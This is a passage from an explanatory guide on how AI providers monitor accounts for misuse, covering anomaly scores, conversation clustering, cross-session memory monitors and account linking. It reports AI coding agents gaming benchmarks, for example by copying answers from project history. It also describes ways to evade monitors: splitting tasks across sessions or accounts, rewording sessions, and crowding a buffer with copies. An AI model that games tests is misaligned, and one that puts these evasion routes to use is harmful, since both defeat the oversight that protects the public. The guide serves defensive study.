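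| Order of tool calls | Scanning a network, then trying passwords | An authorised security test |

Whether an account's activity is unusual depends on what it is compared with. For example, 5,000 requests in a day is extreme compared with all users, but it may be average for a business that runs a customer-service chatbot. If the account sent about 20 a day until last week, the jump is worth investigating even if the owner is a business, because someone may have stolen the account.

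Comparing an account with its own past doesn't work for new accounts, or for the steady offenders mentioned in the last section. An offender can also shift the baseline gradually. If he sends 5% more requests each week, no week looks unusual next to the one before, but after a year he is sending over 12 times as many. Comparing accounts with their peers works only if the provider picks the right peers, and a criminal who claims to be a security tester will look ordinary among security testers. Comparing everyone with everyone ranks people as highly unusual simply for belonging to a minority, such as those who work at night or write in a rare language.

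The provider also has to learn what is ordinary from a log that already contains offenders. MathWorks, a maker of mathematical software, distinguishes between looking for outliers in data that may already contain some and checking new data against examples known to be clean. Providers rarely have a clean log, so anything offenders do often enough will become part of the model of ordinary behaviour.

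### Rate rules in security products

The simplest anomaly detectors are rate rules, which set a fixed limit on one or more measurements. Security companies publish such rules for customers who run AI systems.

Splunk's *Ollama Excessive API Requests* looks for any network address that sends more than 120 requests in five minutes to Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computers. Splunk lists the likely false positives as batch jobs, monitoring tools, automated software builds, load tests and several users behind one network address. Thirty colleagues who share an office connection would exceed the limit if each sent five requests within five minutes.

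The rule counts in fixed five-minute blocks, so it can miss a burst split across two blocks, just as monthly counts can miss one split across two months. Splunk leaves the rule off by default and warns that the logs don't establish malicious intent. When a customer turns it on, the rule produces only an intermediate finding with a risk score of 20.

Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* combines three measurements for users of Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to AI models. Over the past hour, a user must have

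- sent at least one prompt of more than 5,000 tokens
- made more than 10 requests
- received responses averaging more than 500 tokens.

The rule then calculates a risk score and keeps users who score above 10:

score = (longest prompt / 1,000) × requests × (average response / 500)

The last step has no effect, because anyone who passes the first three tests already scores at least 5 × 11 × 1 = 55. The limits are also low enough to catch someone who pastes in a long report and asks ten detailed questions about it. Elastic therefore tells investigators to check three things that the measurements don't show: whether the user is a person or a script, whether the activity took place at a normal time of day, and whether there is a business reason for it.

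Two other rules flag behaviour that is more suspicious in itself. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) flags anyone who triggers a customer's content filters more than once, so it is a strike rule with a limit of two. Elastic lists two causes of false positives: users who misunderstood the policy and policies that are too strict. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) flags people who repeatedly bypass the filters within a minute, which may wrongly include staff who are testing a new model.

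### Isolation forest, step by step

Someone has to choose every limit in a rate rule. An isolation forest needs no limits, and it can use many measurements at once. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012), in *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, describe anomalies as "few and different", which makes them easy to separate from everything else. The method skips the step of modelling ordinary behaviour and measures directly how easy each account is to separate:

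1. Choose one measurement at random.
2. Choose a random value between the lowest and highest on that measurement, and split the accounts into those below it and those above it.
3. Repeat within each group until every account is alone. The result is one tree.
4. Count the splits it took to isolate each account.
5. Build many trees and average the counts.

The average *h* then becomes a score between 0 and 1:

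score = 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *c* = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)) − 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n*

*n* is the number of accounts in each tree, and *c* is a typical number of splits for a tree of that size (2.9 for six accounts). An account that takes *c* splits on average scores 0.5, and one that takes fewer splits scores higher.

In the table, the first tree happens to split on requests at 230 a day, which isolates E immediately. It then splits the others on refusals at 20%, which isolates F. The remaining four accounts are close together and each take two more splits to isolate. The last two columns give the exact averages over all possible trees.

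| Account | Requests a day | Share refused | Splits in first tree | Average splits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 4 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
| B | 20 | 2% | 4 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| C | 30 | 3% | 4 | 4.2 | 0.36 |
| D | 40 | 4% | 4 | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| E | 410 | 5% | 1 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| F | 50 | 41% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.65 |

Suppose E is a shop that translates its product descriptions every night, F is a crime novelist whose murder scenes the model keeps refusing to write, and B writes scam emails so bland that the model rarely refuses them. The forest ranks E and F, which are innocent, as the most unusual of the six accounts, and ranks B, the offender, fifth.

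The algorithm worked correctly. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that the method is effective at finding points that lie far from the others in a finite sample, but B isn't far from the other accounts on these two measurements. Measuring how many different people each account writes to might expose B, but adding measurements indiscriminately makes the method worse. If B stands out on only one of 20 measurements, only about 5% of a tree's splits will use that measurement.

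The method takes little computation because each tree needs only a small random sample of accounts. Weka's *IsolationForest*, a free implementation, builds 100 trees from 256 accounts each by default. Small samples also reduce masking, in which similar anomalies make each other look ordinary. If a spam network has 500 of a million accounts, fewer than 1% of samples will contain more than one of them. But if a fifth of all accounts sent the same spam, each sample would contain about 51 of those accounts, and the forest would score spamming as normal.

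### Grouping conversations by meaning

Numerical measurements reveal little about what people ask for. In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in the text of conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two and leaves out names and other private details.
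2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The *k*-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre.
4. A larger language model names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside.
5. The system arranges the clusters into broader categories, which staff can browse on a map or as a tree.

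Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running their system on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49. In a test on about 19,500 artificial conversations, the system assigned 94% to the correct one of 20 broad topics. For topics involving harmful requests, the figure was 84%.

For general research, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, because a description of a tiny group could identify its members. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from systems like Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep. The number of clusters, *k*, also affects how small a group can be and still get its own cluster. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because offenders could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

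A minimum cluster size can hide even large groups when Clio runs on a sample. If the provider samples 1 million of its 100 million conversations, a group needs about 5,000 conversations in the full log to have 50 in the sample. The minimum number of accounts is a bigger obstacle to finding repeat offenders. If one person's 10,000 violations on a single account filled an entire cluster, the system would discard it.

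Anthropic therefore turns these limits off when it uses Clio to enforce its rules, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results back to accounts. In one search, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them. They used other clusters to find a network of accounts that shared a complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and to find people reselling access to Claude.

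Clio isn't good at finding lone offenders, even with the limits turned off. It has to put every conversation into some cluster, so a handful of strange ones may end up in a large, harmless cluster whose name doesn't mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Clusters can also show where an existing monitor fails. The researchers had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared its ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the language model's ratings as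 correct, so it can't reveal misuse that both systems miss.

Anthropic did not take automated action based only on clusters. When its staff checked clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations in each one didn't clearly belong there. If a cluster held 1,000 conversations, each from a different account, banning every account would include about 30 because of sorting errors alone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) reported that investigators had used Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarisation in cases that ended in bans. Hierarchical summarisation combines summaries of individual interactions into broader ones, which Anthropic says exposes harms that are visible only in aggregate, such as click farms. The monitor also has instructions to flag openly harmful use that its written list of harms doesn't precisely describe.

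### Comparing groups of agents

Clio shows what a log contains, and staff must then decide which clusters look suspicious. Hodoscope, a tool built by Zhong and colleagues, narrows the search by comparing groups of agents and pointing reviewers to whatever one group does unusually often. It is meant for cases where reviewers don't yet know what kind of misconduct to look for.

Hodoscope divides each agent run into individual actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model describes what each action did and why, leaving out details of the particular project so that similar actions get similar descriptions. The tool then converts the descriptions into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map. For each group, it estimates how densely the actions are packed around every point on the map, and calculates

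difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

A positive difference means that the group takes that kind of action more often than the others do. Reviewers can explore the map themselves or follow a suggested reading order, which starts with the action that has the largest difference. It then favours actions that have a large difference and are far from those already chosen, so that reviewers don't keep reading near-identical actions.

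The researchers tried it on more than 63,000 actions from three coding tests. In Commit0, agents rewrite code removed from a project. The tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. In SWE-bench, agents fix known software faults. The bottom four rows show the average number of actions a reviewer would read, up to and including the first clear case of cheating.

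| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group searched | MiniMax-M2.5 (940 actions) | GPT-5 on impossible tasks (26,375) | iQuest-Coder-V1 (4,006) |
| Comparison group | 14 other models (17,563) | GPT-5 on the original tasks (6,966) | 4 other models (7,853) |
| Clear cheating in group searched | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
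| Hodoscope without the descriptions | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Uniform random sampling | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with uniform sampling. The reduction was greatest on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest. Comparing groups accounted for most of the reduction on that test but made almost no difference on the other two. In those tests, the cheating actions were so similar that they formed a dense cluster, and reading the densest parts of the map first was nearly enough to find them.

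These figures apply only when the reviewer is already searching the right group. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect might have to check several, though the first suggestions for all of them come to only 15 actions. The figures also measure only the time to the first example, not recall, so a reviewer who finds one case still doesn't know how many others there are.

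The cheating on Commit0 was previously unknown. The test's designers had removed the code but left the project's history in place, so agents could read earlier versions and copy the answers. After the maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The cheating on the other two tests was already known. In all three cases, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and read no more than 12 actions.

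The method needs a suitable comparison group. If every group cheats equally often in the same way, the difference is zero and the map shows nothing unusual. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding misconduct by most agents, which a later section covers. A violation that occurs in only one run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster.

Zhong and colleagues compared models and tasks, not users. A provider could try the same method to compare this week's accounts with last month's, or one business customer's agents with those of similar customers. The method would be much harder to use on a single account, because a few dozen actions are too few to estimate a density reliably.

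Once reviewers understand a new kind of misuse, they can add it to a monitor's instructions, but this doesn't always help. The researchers gave several monitors six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. At a false positive rate of 5%, recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1, an older model, but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus too narrowly on those tricks. A provider should therefore test a monitor again after adding examples to its instructions.

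### When an anomaly counts as evidence

A search for unusual behaviour often flags actions that are allowed, and often misses prohibited actions because they are common. To find common violations, the provider needs a monitor for the rule in question or a random sample of the log.

When offences are rare, anomaly scores can help reviewers decide which accounts to read. Take the earlier example, in which 100 of 10 million accounts belong to offenders, and suppose that 30 of the 100 are among the most unusual 0.1% of accounts. Reviewers who read those 10,000 accounts will find one offender for every 333 they open, compared with one in 100,000 if they choose accounts at random. But 99.7% of the accounts they read will still be innocent, and they will miss the other 70 offenders.

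The provider can use the score as evidence against an account if it knows how much more common that score is among offenders than among innocent users. Here, 30% of offenders and about 0.1% of innocent users are on the list, so being on it multiplies the odds of guilt by about 300. One flag from the monitor described in the first section multiplies the odds by 900. Together, the two raise the probability of guilt to about 73%.

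That calculation assumes that innocent users who behave unusually are no more likely to get a false flag than anyone else. If an account is on the list because it sends a huge number of requests, it will also collect more false flags, and multiplying the two figures counts the same heavy use twice. The provider should compare such an account with others that send about as many requests before treating the score as separate evidence.

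The figure of 300 is also hard to measure. If reviewers have mostly read unusual accounts, nearly all the offenders they know about will be unusual, and the score will look much better than it is. To avoid this bias, the provider needs to base its estimate on offenders it found in some other way, such as through random sampling or reports from victims. It also needs to update the estimate regularly, because offenders may change their behaviour once they learn what the provider measures.

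Until a provider has such an estimate, it should use anomaly scores only to choose which logs to read, or for steps that barely inconvenience an innocent user. If an account suddenly sends 250 times its usual number of requests from a new country, asking the owner to log in again is reasonable even if most such cases are harmless. A ban needs proof of a violation. Sometimes the unusual pattern leads directly to a violation, as when Anthropic found people reselling access, but its staff still investigated the accounts before removing them.

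## Combining evidence across one account's sessions

Counting flags works only if a monitor can recognise a violation in at least some of an account's sessions. It fails for misuse such as click farms, which defraud advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a user who asks an AI agent to click a button could be testing a website. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* makes the same point about violence and other serious harm.

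People can also divide a harmful task among sessions on purpose. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried two harmful tasks on nine models and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when it was divided among separate sessions. The effect varied a lot, and dividing the task made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

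If each of an account's 50 sessions looks harmless on its own, the account's total flag count is zero. The provider needs a stateful monitor, which uses evidence from earlier sessions, and has to decide what that monitor should store. The table compares four designs.

| Memory | Input | What it stores | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer of past requests | Each request, scored alone | The 30 highest-scoring requests | A verdict on the user | Misses requests that look harmless alone |
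| Ranked selection | Each message, compared with what the agent is allowed to do | Up to 50 unusual messages | A verdict on a series of sessions | Needs a clear idea of normal use |
| Summaries of summaries | Each interaction in full | A short summary of each, and a report on the user | A harm rating with links to the evidence | May omit details that matter only later |
| Inventory of capabilities | The AI system's outputs in each session | A list of what the account has obtained | The share of a known attack's components | Misses unlisted attacks and keeps growing |

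### Keeping the most suspicious messages

The simplest memory for a monitor is a rolling window of the account's latest requests. Brown and colleagues tested one in their 2025 work on covert misuse. It worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful but failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones. If the window holds 30 requests and the attacker sends 40 harmless requests after each harmful one, the window never contains two harmful requests at once.

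They therefore tried keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the latest:

1. A classifier scores each new request on its own.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. A language model reads those requests together and decides whether the user is harmful.

They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small classifier as the reader in step 3, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger model. The buffer therefore helped more when the reader was more capable.

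With recall set at 90% or 99%, the buffer's precision was between 12% and 19%, so more than four in five flags were wrong. Brown and colleagues list the share of wrong flags as the "false positive rate", but it isn't the share of innocent users flagged. The test was hard because the harmless requests were about the same hazardous subjects as the harmful ones.

The buffer depends on harmful requests looking at least slightly worse than harmless ones when scored alone. If an offender's requests look less suspicious than a chemistry student's, the student's requests will fill the buffer. The assumption is doubtful for divided tasks, on which a standard safety classifier had an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

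Some models can now read a million tokens at once, so a provider might prefer to give the model the account's entire history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with giving the model a ranked selection of messages. The test had 26 attacks, each spread over a series of sessions with a business agent, such as a customer-support assistant, and 28 harmless series, half of them designed to resemble attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every series three ways: one session at a time, from the whole log, and from a selection of up to 50 messages.

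The system selects messages by turning each one into an embedding and measuring how far it is from examples of what that agent is allowed to do. It discards messages that look ordinary and ranks the rest. If more than 50 remain, it merges the most similar ones.

Azarafrooz also had another model reword the sessions that had been flagged on their own, so that they looked like authorised work.

| What the model read | Attacks found | Attacks found after rewording | Ordinary series flagged | Attack-like harmless series flagged |
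|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The selection | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model was no better at finding attacks when it read the whole log than when it read sessions one at a time. The logs filled at most 15% of its context window, so lack of space wasn't the problem. After the rewording, the model missed six attacks in the whole log that it caught when reading the sessions separately, probably because so many harmless-looking sessions surrounded the suspicious ones.

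The selection did best, but Azarafrooz warns that the samples are too small to give more than a rough indication. The attacks also had no more than 40 messages each, so a selection of 50 could always hold a whole attack. The test therefore supports filtering out ordinary messages, but it can't show how well the method would work on an account with thousands of sessions. Ordinary messages would also be harder to identify for a general chatbot, which people use for almost anything, than for an agent with one narrow job.

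Any monitor that reads a user's words is vulnerable to manipulation by that user. In some of Azarafrooz's attacks, the attacker claims in a final session that the earlier ones were an authorised security drill and asks for the alert to be withdrawn. The monitor can't verify this claim, so the test counts a dropped alert as a missed attack.

### Summarising each session, then the user

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation to monitor Claude's computer use, a feature it launched in October 2024. A model first summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report with a harm rating and references to typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the interactions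 it cites and a random sample of the others, in case the report cites only the worst examples.

Every session leaves some trace in this kind of memory, even if it didn't look suspicious at the time. The instruction to look beyond Anthropic's written list of harms also helped, because the monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover.

A summary can leave out an important detail. Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. If a task depends on details from five sessions, and each summary has an independent 2% chance of omitting something important, the chance that at least one is incomplete is about 10%. The real risk may be higher, because a person checking one interaction can't know which details will matter when combined with later ones.

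Sumers and colleagues compared the ratings of whole users with reviewers' judgements but published no recall or false positive rate, so the method is hard to compare with the others. There was also little serious misuse to find; apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they saw was a small amount of advertising spam.

### Listing what the account has obtained

Buffers, selections and summaries all have to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. Isak and Dressman's method, Magnet, instead keeps a list of the capabilities that an account has obtained, such as a piece of working code or a set of instructions. It works as follows:

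1. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires.
2. A language model reads the AI system's outputs in a session and marks each capability as 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not.
3. The system adds any new capabilities to the account's inventory.
4. It flags the account when the inventory covers a set share of the list for any attack.

If *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the marks from the account's *n* sessions, the inventory is

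*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

so a capability stays in the inventory once any session has produced it. In this example, an attack requires capabilities A to E, and the provider flags an account that has three of them.

| Session | Capabilities produced | Inventory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | No flag |
| 2 | None | A | No flag |
| 3 | C | A, C | No flag |
| 4 | A | A, C | No flag |
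| 5 | D | A, C, D | Flag |

Obtaining component A twice makes no difference, and neither does any number of harmless sessions. The model reads only outputs, so a false explanation in the user's request can't hide what the user received. A reviewer can easily check the flag because it lists the components the account has obtained.

With 200 capabilities, the inventory takes only 25 bytes per account, or 30 GB for 1.2 billion accounts. Most of the computation goes into running a language model on the output of every session.

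Magnet can't find attacks whose components nobody has listed. The provider also has to choose how much of a list an account must cover before flagging it. If the provider waits for all five components, the attacker already has everything he needs, but acting on two would flag many more innocent people. Timing is difficult even within one transcript. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on divided tasks. All 17 were poor at raising the first flag after the agent's first harmful step but before the task was complete.

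### How much the memory helps

Isak and Dressman tested three methods on 336 scenarios: reviewing each session alone, a ranked selection of 20 messages, and Magnet. They summarise the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Magnet's reported F1 of 84.0% and recall of 75.0% together imply a precision of about 95.5%. The paper describes the scenarios as balanced, and all the percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. The last two columns are based on that assumed split.

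| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Ranked selection | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Both methods with a memory found far more attacks than reviewing sessions separately did. They differed from each other by only five attacks, which could easily be due to chance. The attacks covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and an improvised weapon, and the expert lists already included both.

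The researchers then tested whether an attacker could crowd out evidence by repeating messages. For each of 100 attacks, they copied the messages from one session up to 25 times and measured recall again.

| Copies of the session | Ranked selection | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that repetition defeats the selection but not Magnet. The selection did better with 5, 10 or 15 copies than with one, and it beat Magnet at 15. Magnet's recall should not have fallen, because repeating a session can't remove anything from an inventory. The 11-point range in its recall is probably noise, since a recall near 67% measured on 100 attacks has a standard error of about 5 points. The selection's drop from 71% to 44% is too large to dismiss as noise.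 The selection has only 20 places, so 20 copies of one suspicious message are enough to push out everything else.

A provider could prevent much of this by removing near-identical messages before ranking them. Azarafrooz's selection already merges similar messages when it is full, so the result may not apply to that version. Brown and colleagues' buffer could have the same problem if it keeps duplicates.

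Harmless sessions hurt detection much less than copies did. Isak and Dressman write in their introduction that harmless sessions weaken the ranked selection, but in their results, adding these sessions to the attacks barely changed any method's F1.

### One offender in 10,000 accounts

Half of the scenarios in Magnet's test were attacks, but offenders in a real log are far rarer. Six of the 168 harmless scenarios were falsely flagged, a false positive rate of about 3.6%. The table applies each method's error rates to 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 (one in 10,000) belong to offenders.

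| Method | Offenders found | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 446 | about 179,000 | 0.25% |
| Ranked selection | 720 | about 417,000 | 0.17% |
| Magnet | 750 | about 357,000 | 0.21% |

Magnet's precision falls from 95.5% to about 0.2%, and its F1 from 84% to 0.4%, although the method hasn't changed. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. Even that limit would be much too loose here, because it would allow almost a million false positives.

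A Magnet flag makes an account about 21 times as likely to belong to an offender (75% divided by 3.6%). This helps reviewers decide which accounts to examine next, but if they read every flagged account, they would open about 477 for each offender they found. A flag from single-session review is slightly stronger evidence, making an account about 25 times as likely to belong to an offender. Magnet finds 304 more offenders than single-session review, but it also flags about 179,000 more innocent accounts.

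The 3.6% is based on only six false flags, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. The harmless scenarios also included failed attacks along with ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A provider may well want to know about a failed attack, so some of the six flags might not be mistakes in practice. Ordinary users might trigger fewer false flags, or they might trigger more if their accounts are much longer than the ones in the test.

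The provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.0075%, or one innocent account in 13,000, to reach 50% precision with Magnet's recall. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, it would have to test about 40,000 innocent accounts and flag none of them.

### Inventories that only grow

An inventory whose entries never expire will eventually flag many innocent people. Suppose each session has a 0.1% chance of producing any given capability for an innocent reason, these events are independent, and the provider flags an account with three of the five capabilities on a list.

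| Sessions | Chance of having a given capability | Chance of a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.008% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 240 | 21% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 99% | nearly 100% |

These figures are for one list, and every additional list gives an innocent user another way to be flagged. Real users' sessions also aren't independent. A web developer might produce several items on a list for online fraud in an ordinary week. Shared accounts are worse, because if a business serves 1,000 sessions a day, different people could together produce most of a list by the evening. If the business supplies an identifier for each of its users, the provider should keep a separate inventory for each user.

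Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attacks, which shows whether the attacks get lost among them. They did not make the innocent accounts longer, so their test doesn't measure this risk.

Expiring old capabilities makes wrongful flags much less likely. For someone with 20 sessions a month, the chance of a wrongful flag within a year is about one in 15 if the inventory never expires, and about one in 400 if each capability expires after 30 days. But with a 30-day expiry, an offender who obtains one component every 20 days would never have more than two in the inventory, and Magnet is meant to catch this kind of slow accumulation. A provider could use a longer period for the most dangerous attacks and accept more reviews of innocent accounts.

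As with counts of flags, the provider should adjust for an account's number of sessions. In the example, an innocent account with 1,000 sessions has 3.2 of the five capabilities on average, so having three is normal. An innocent account with 20 sessions has 0.1 on average, so having three would be very unusual. Capabilities that many innocent users obtain should count for less than rare ones. If the provider knows how often innocent users obtain each capability, it could use the sequential tests described earlier instead of a fixed threshold.

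Reviewers also can't check an entry once the provider has deleted the transcript. Saving the output behind each entry would solve this, but the provider would then keep some of its most sensitive data the longest.

A monitor with a longer memory still covers only one account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the value of stateful monitoring depends on the span of interactions the monitor can see, and a user who divides a task among several accounts may leave too little evidence on any one of them to trigger a flag.

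## Linking activity spread over many accounts

Suppose a provider reviews any account that gets three flags in 30 days. A person who sends 12 prohibited requests in that period, two from each of six accounts, would not trigger a review even if the monitor flagged all 12, because each account would have only two flags.

The provider can link accounts that seem to belong to one actor and add up their flags, or it can group similar requests no matter which accounts sent them. Wrongly linking accounts can get an innocent person banned, while wrongly grouping requests may only get someone's request refused.

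### Signals that link accounts

Each of these signals can suggest that two accounts belong to one actor, but innocent people produce the same matches.

| Signal | Possible link | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for both accounts | A parent pays for the family, or a thief has used someone's card |
| Device | Both accounts use the same computer | People take turns at a library computer |
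| Network | Both accounts connect from one internet address | An office, university or mobile network puts many people behind one address |
| Timing | The accounts appear on the same day or are active in the same minutes | A teacher signs up a class |
| Shared text | Both accounts send nearly identical prompts | Two strangers copied a popular prompt from a website |

A shared detail is stronger evidence that two accounts are connected when fewer unrelated accounts also share it. A payment card that appears on only two accounts is fairly good evidence of a connection, but an IP address used by 5,000 accounts is hardly any evidence.

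The base-rate problem is much worse for linking accounts because there are so many pairs to compare. Even a signal that rarely matches by accident will produce a lot of false links. A provider with *n* accounts has *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, so 10 million accounts make about 50 trillion pairs. If 1,000 offenders have ten accounts each, only 45,000 of those pairs belong to the same offender. A signal that matches one in a million pairs of unrelated accounts would then produce about 50 million false links and at most 45,000 correct ones.

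Starting from an account that reviewers have confirmed belongs to an offender works far better. The provider then makes only 10 million comparisons and should expect about ten false links, alongside up to nine correct ones.

Requiring a second match also reduces false links. If the second match had the same error rate as the first and were independent of it, the 50 million false links would fall to about 50. But members of a family share a card, a computer and a network for the same reason, so three matches between them are only slightly stronger evidence than one. A shared card and a shared unusual prompt are better evidence together, because fewer innocent explanations account for both.

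### How a wrong link transfers guilt

In this example, account A belongs to a fraudster. He pays with a card he stole from the owner of account B, who works in the same office as the owner of account C.

| Account | Confirmed violations | Link | Total if the provider merges all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Same card as B | 4 |
| B | 0 | Same card as A, same network as C | 4 |
| C | 0 | Same network as B | 4 |

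A provider that merges linked accounts and bans anyone with three violations will ban the thief, his victim and the victim's colleague. The colleague has nothing in common with the thief, but both are linked to the victim. Long chains of such links can join thousands of strangers.

The provider should therefore give each link a probability. Suppose it puts the chance that A and B belong to the same person at 70%, and the chance for B and C at 30%. If the links are independent and there is no other evidence, B's owner has a 70% chance of being the offender and C's has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3). Both are below the 95% threshold for a ban calculated earlier. The provider could send both accounts to a reviewer, who might notice that B's owner has reported a stolen card.

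Merging accounts can also make a group of innocent people look guilty. If 50 colleagues each have an independent 5% chance of one false flag in a month, there is a 46% chance that they get at least three between them. A provider that treats the office as one actor, and suspects any actor with three or more flags in a month, will suspect the office about every other month. It should compare a group's flags with the number it would expect from that many innocent accounts, as it does for a single heavy user.

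Whenever the provider acts on a link, it should record the reason for the link and its probability. If the link turns out to be wrong, staff can find every decision that depended on it.

### Grouping requests as they arrive

The stateful online monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 looks for related requests and doesn't try to work out who owns which account. Clio, described earlier, also groups conversations by meaning, but re-sorting the whole log for each new request would be too slow to stop an attack in progress. The online monitor updates its clusters one request at a time:

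1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into an embedding.
3. **Assign.** The system finds the cluster whose centre is most similar to the embedding and adjusts that centre slightly. If no cluster is similar enough, it starts a new one.
4. **Accumulate.** The cluster stores the request with its score, discards exact copies and sorts its entries by suspicion.
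5. **Escalate.** The system calls in a language model as a judge if the request looks suspicious enough on its own, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions. The judge reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it.

Comparing a new request with clusters of stored conversations takes much less computation than comparing it with every conversation. If 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters, the request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

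A cluster has enough evidence when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and at least *k* earlier entries each exceed a minimum score. In an invented example, *k* is 3, the threshold is 1.2, the minimum is 0.3, and a request needs a score of 0.8 to go to the judge on its own. Brown and colleagues tuned their settings on separate data.

| Request | Account | Score | Earlier scores above 0.3 | Sent to the judge? |
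|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.35 | None | No |
| 2 | B | 0.10 | 0.35 | No |
| 3 | C | 0.45 | 0.35 | No |
| 4 | D | 0.50 | 0.45, 0.35 | No |
| 5 | E | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 (total 1.30) | Yes |

None of these requests scores close to 0.8, so a monitor that assessed each one alone would allow all five. The system sends the fifth to the judge despite its low score because of what the other accounts asked. This is how it catches campaigns, but E may be an unrelated user with a similar question.

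The judge is instructed to treat suspicious steps repeated across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It is also instructed to treat the scores only as hints and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or hacking competitions. These cautions matter for innocent users because thirty students working on the same security exercise will produce similar, mildly suspicious requests from 30 accounts, which looks very much like a campaign.

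### What the online monitor catches

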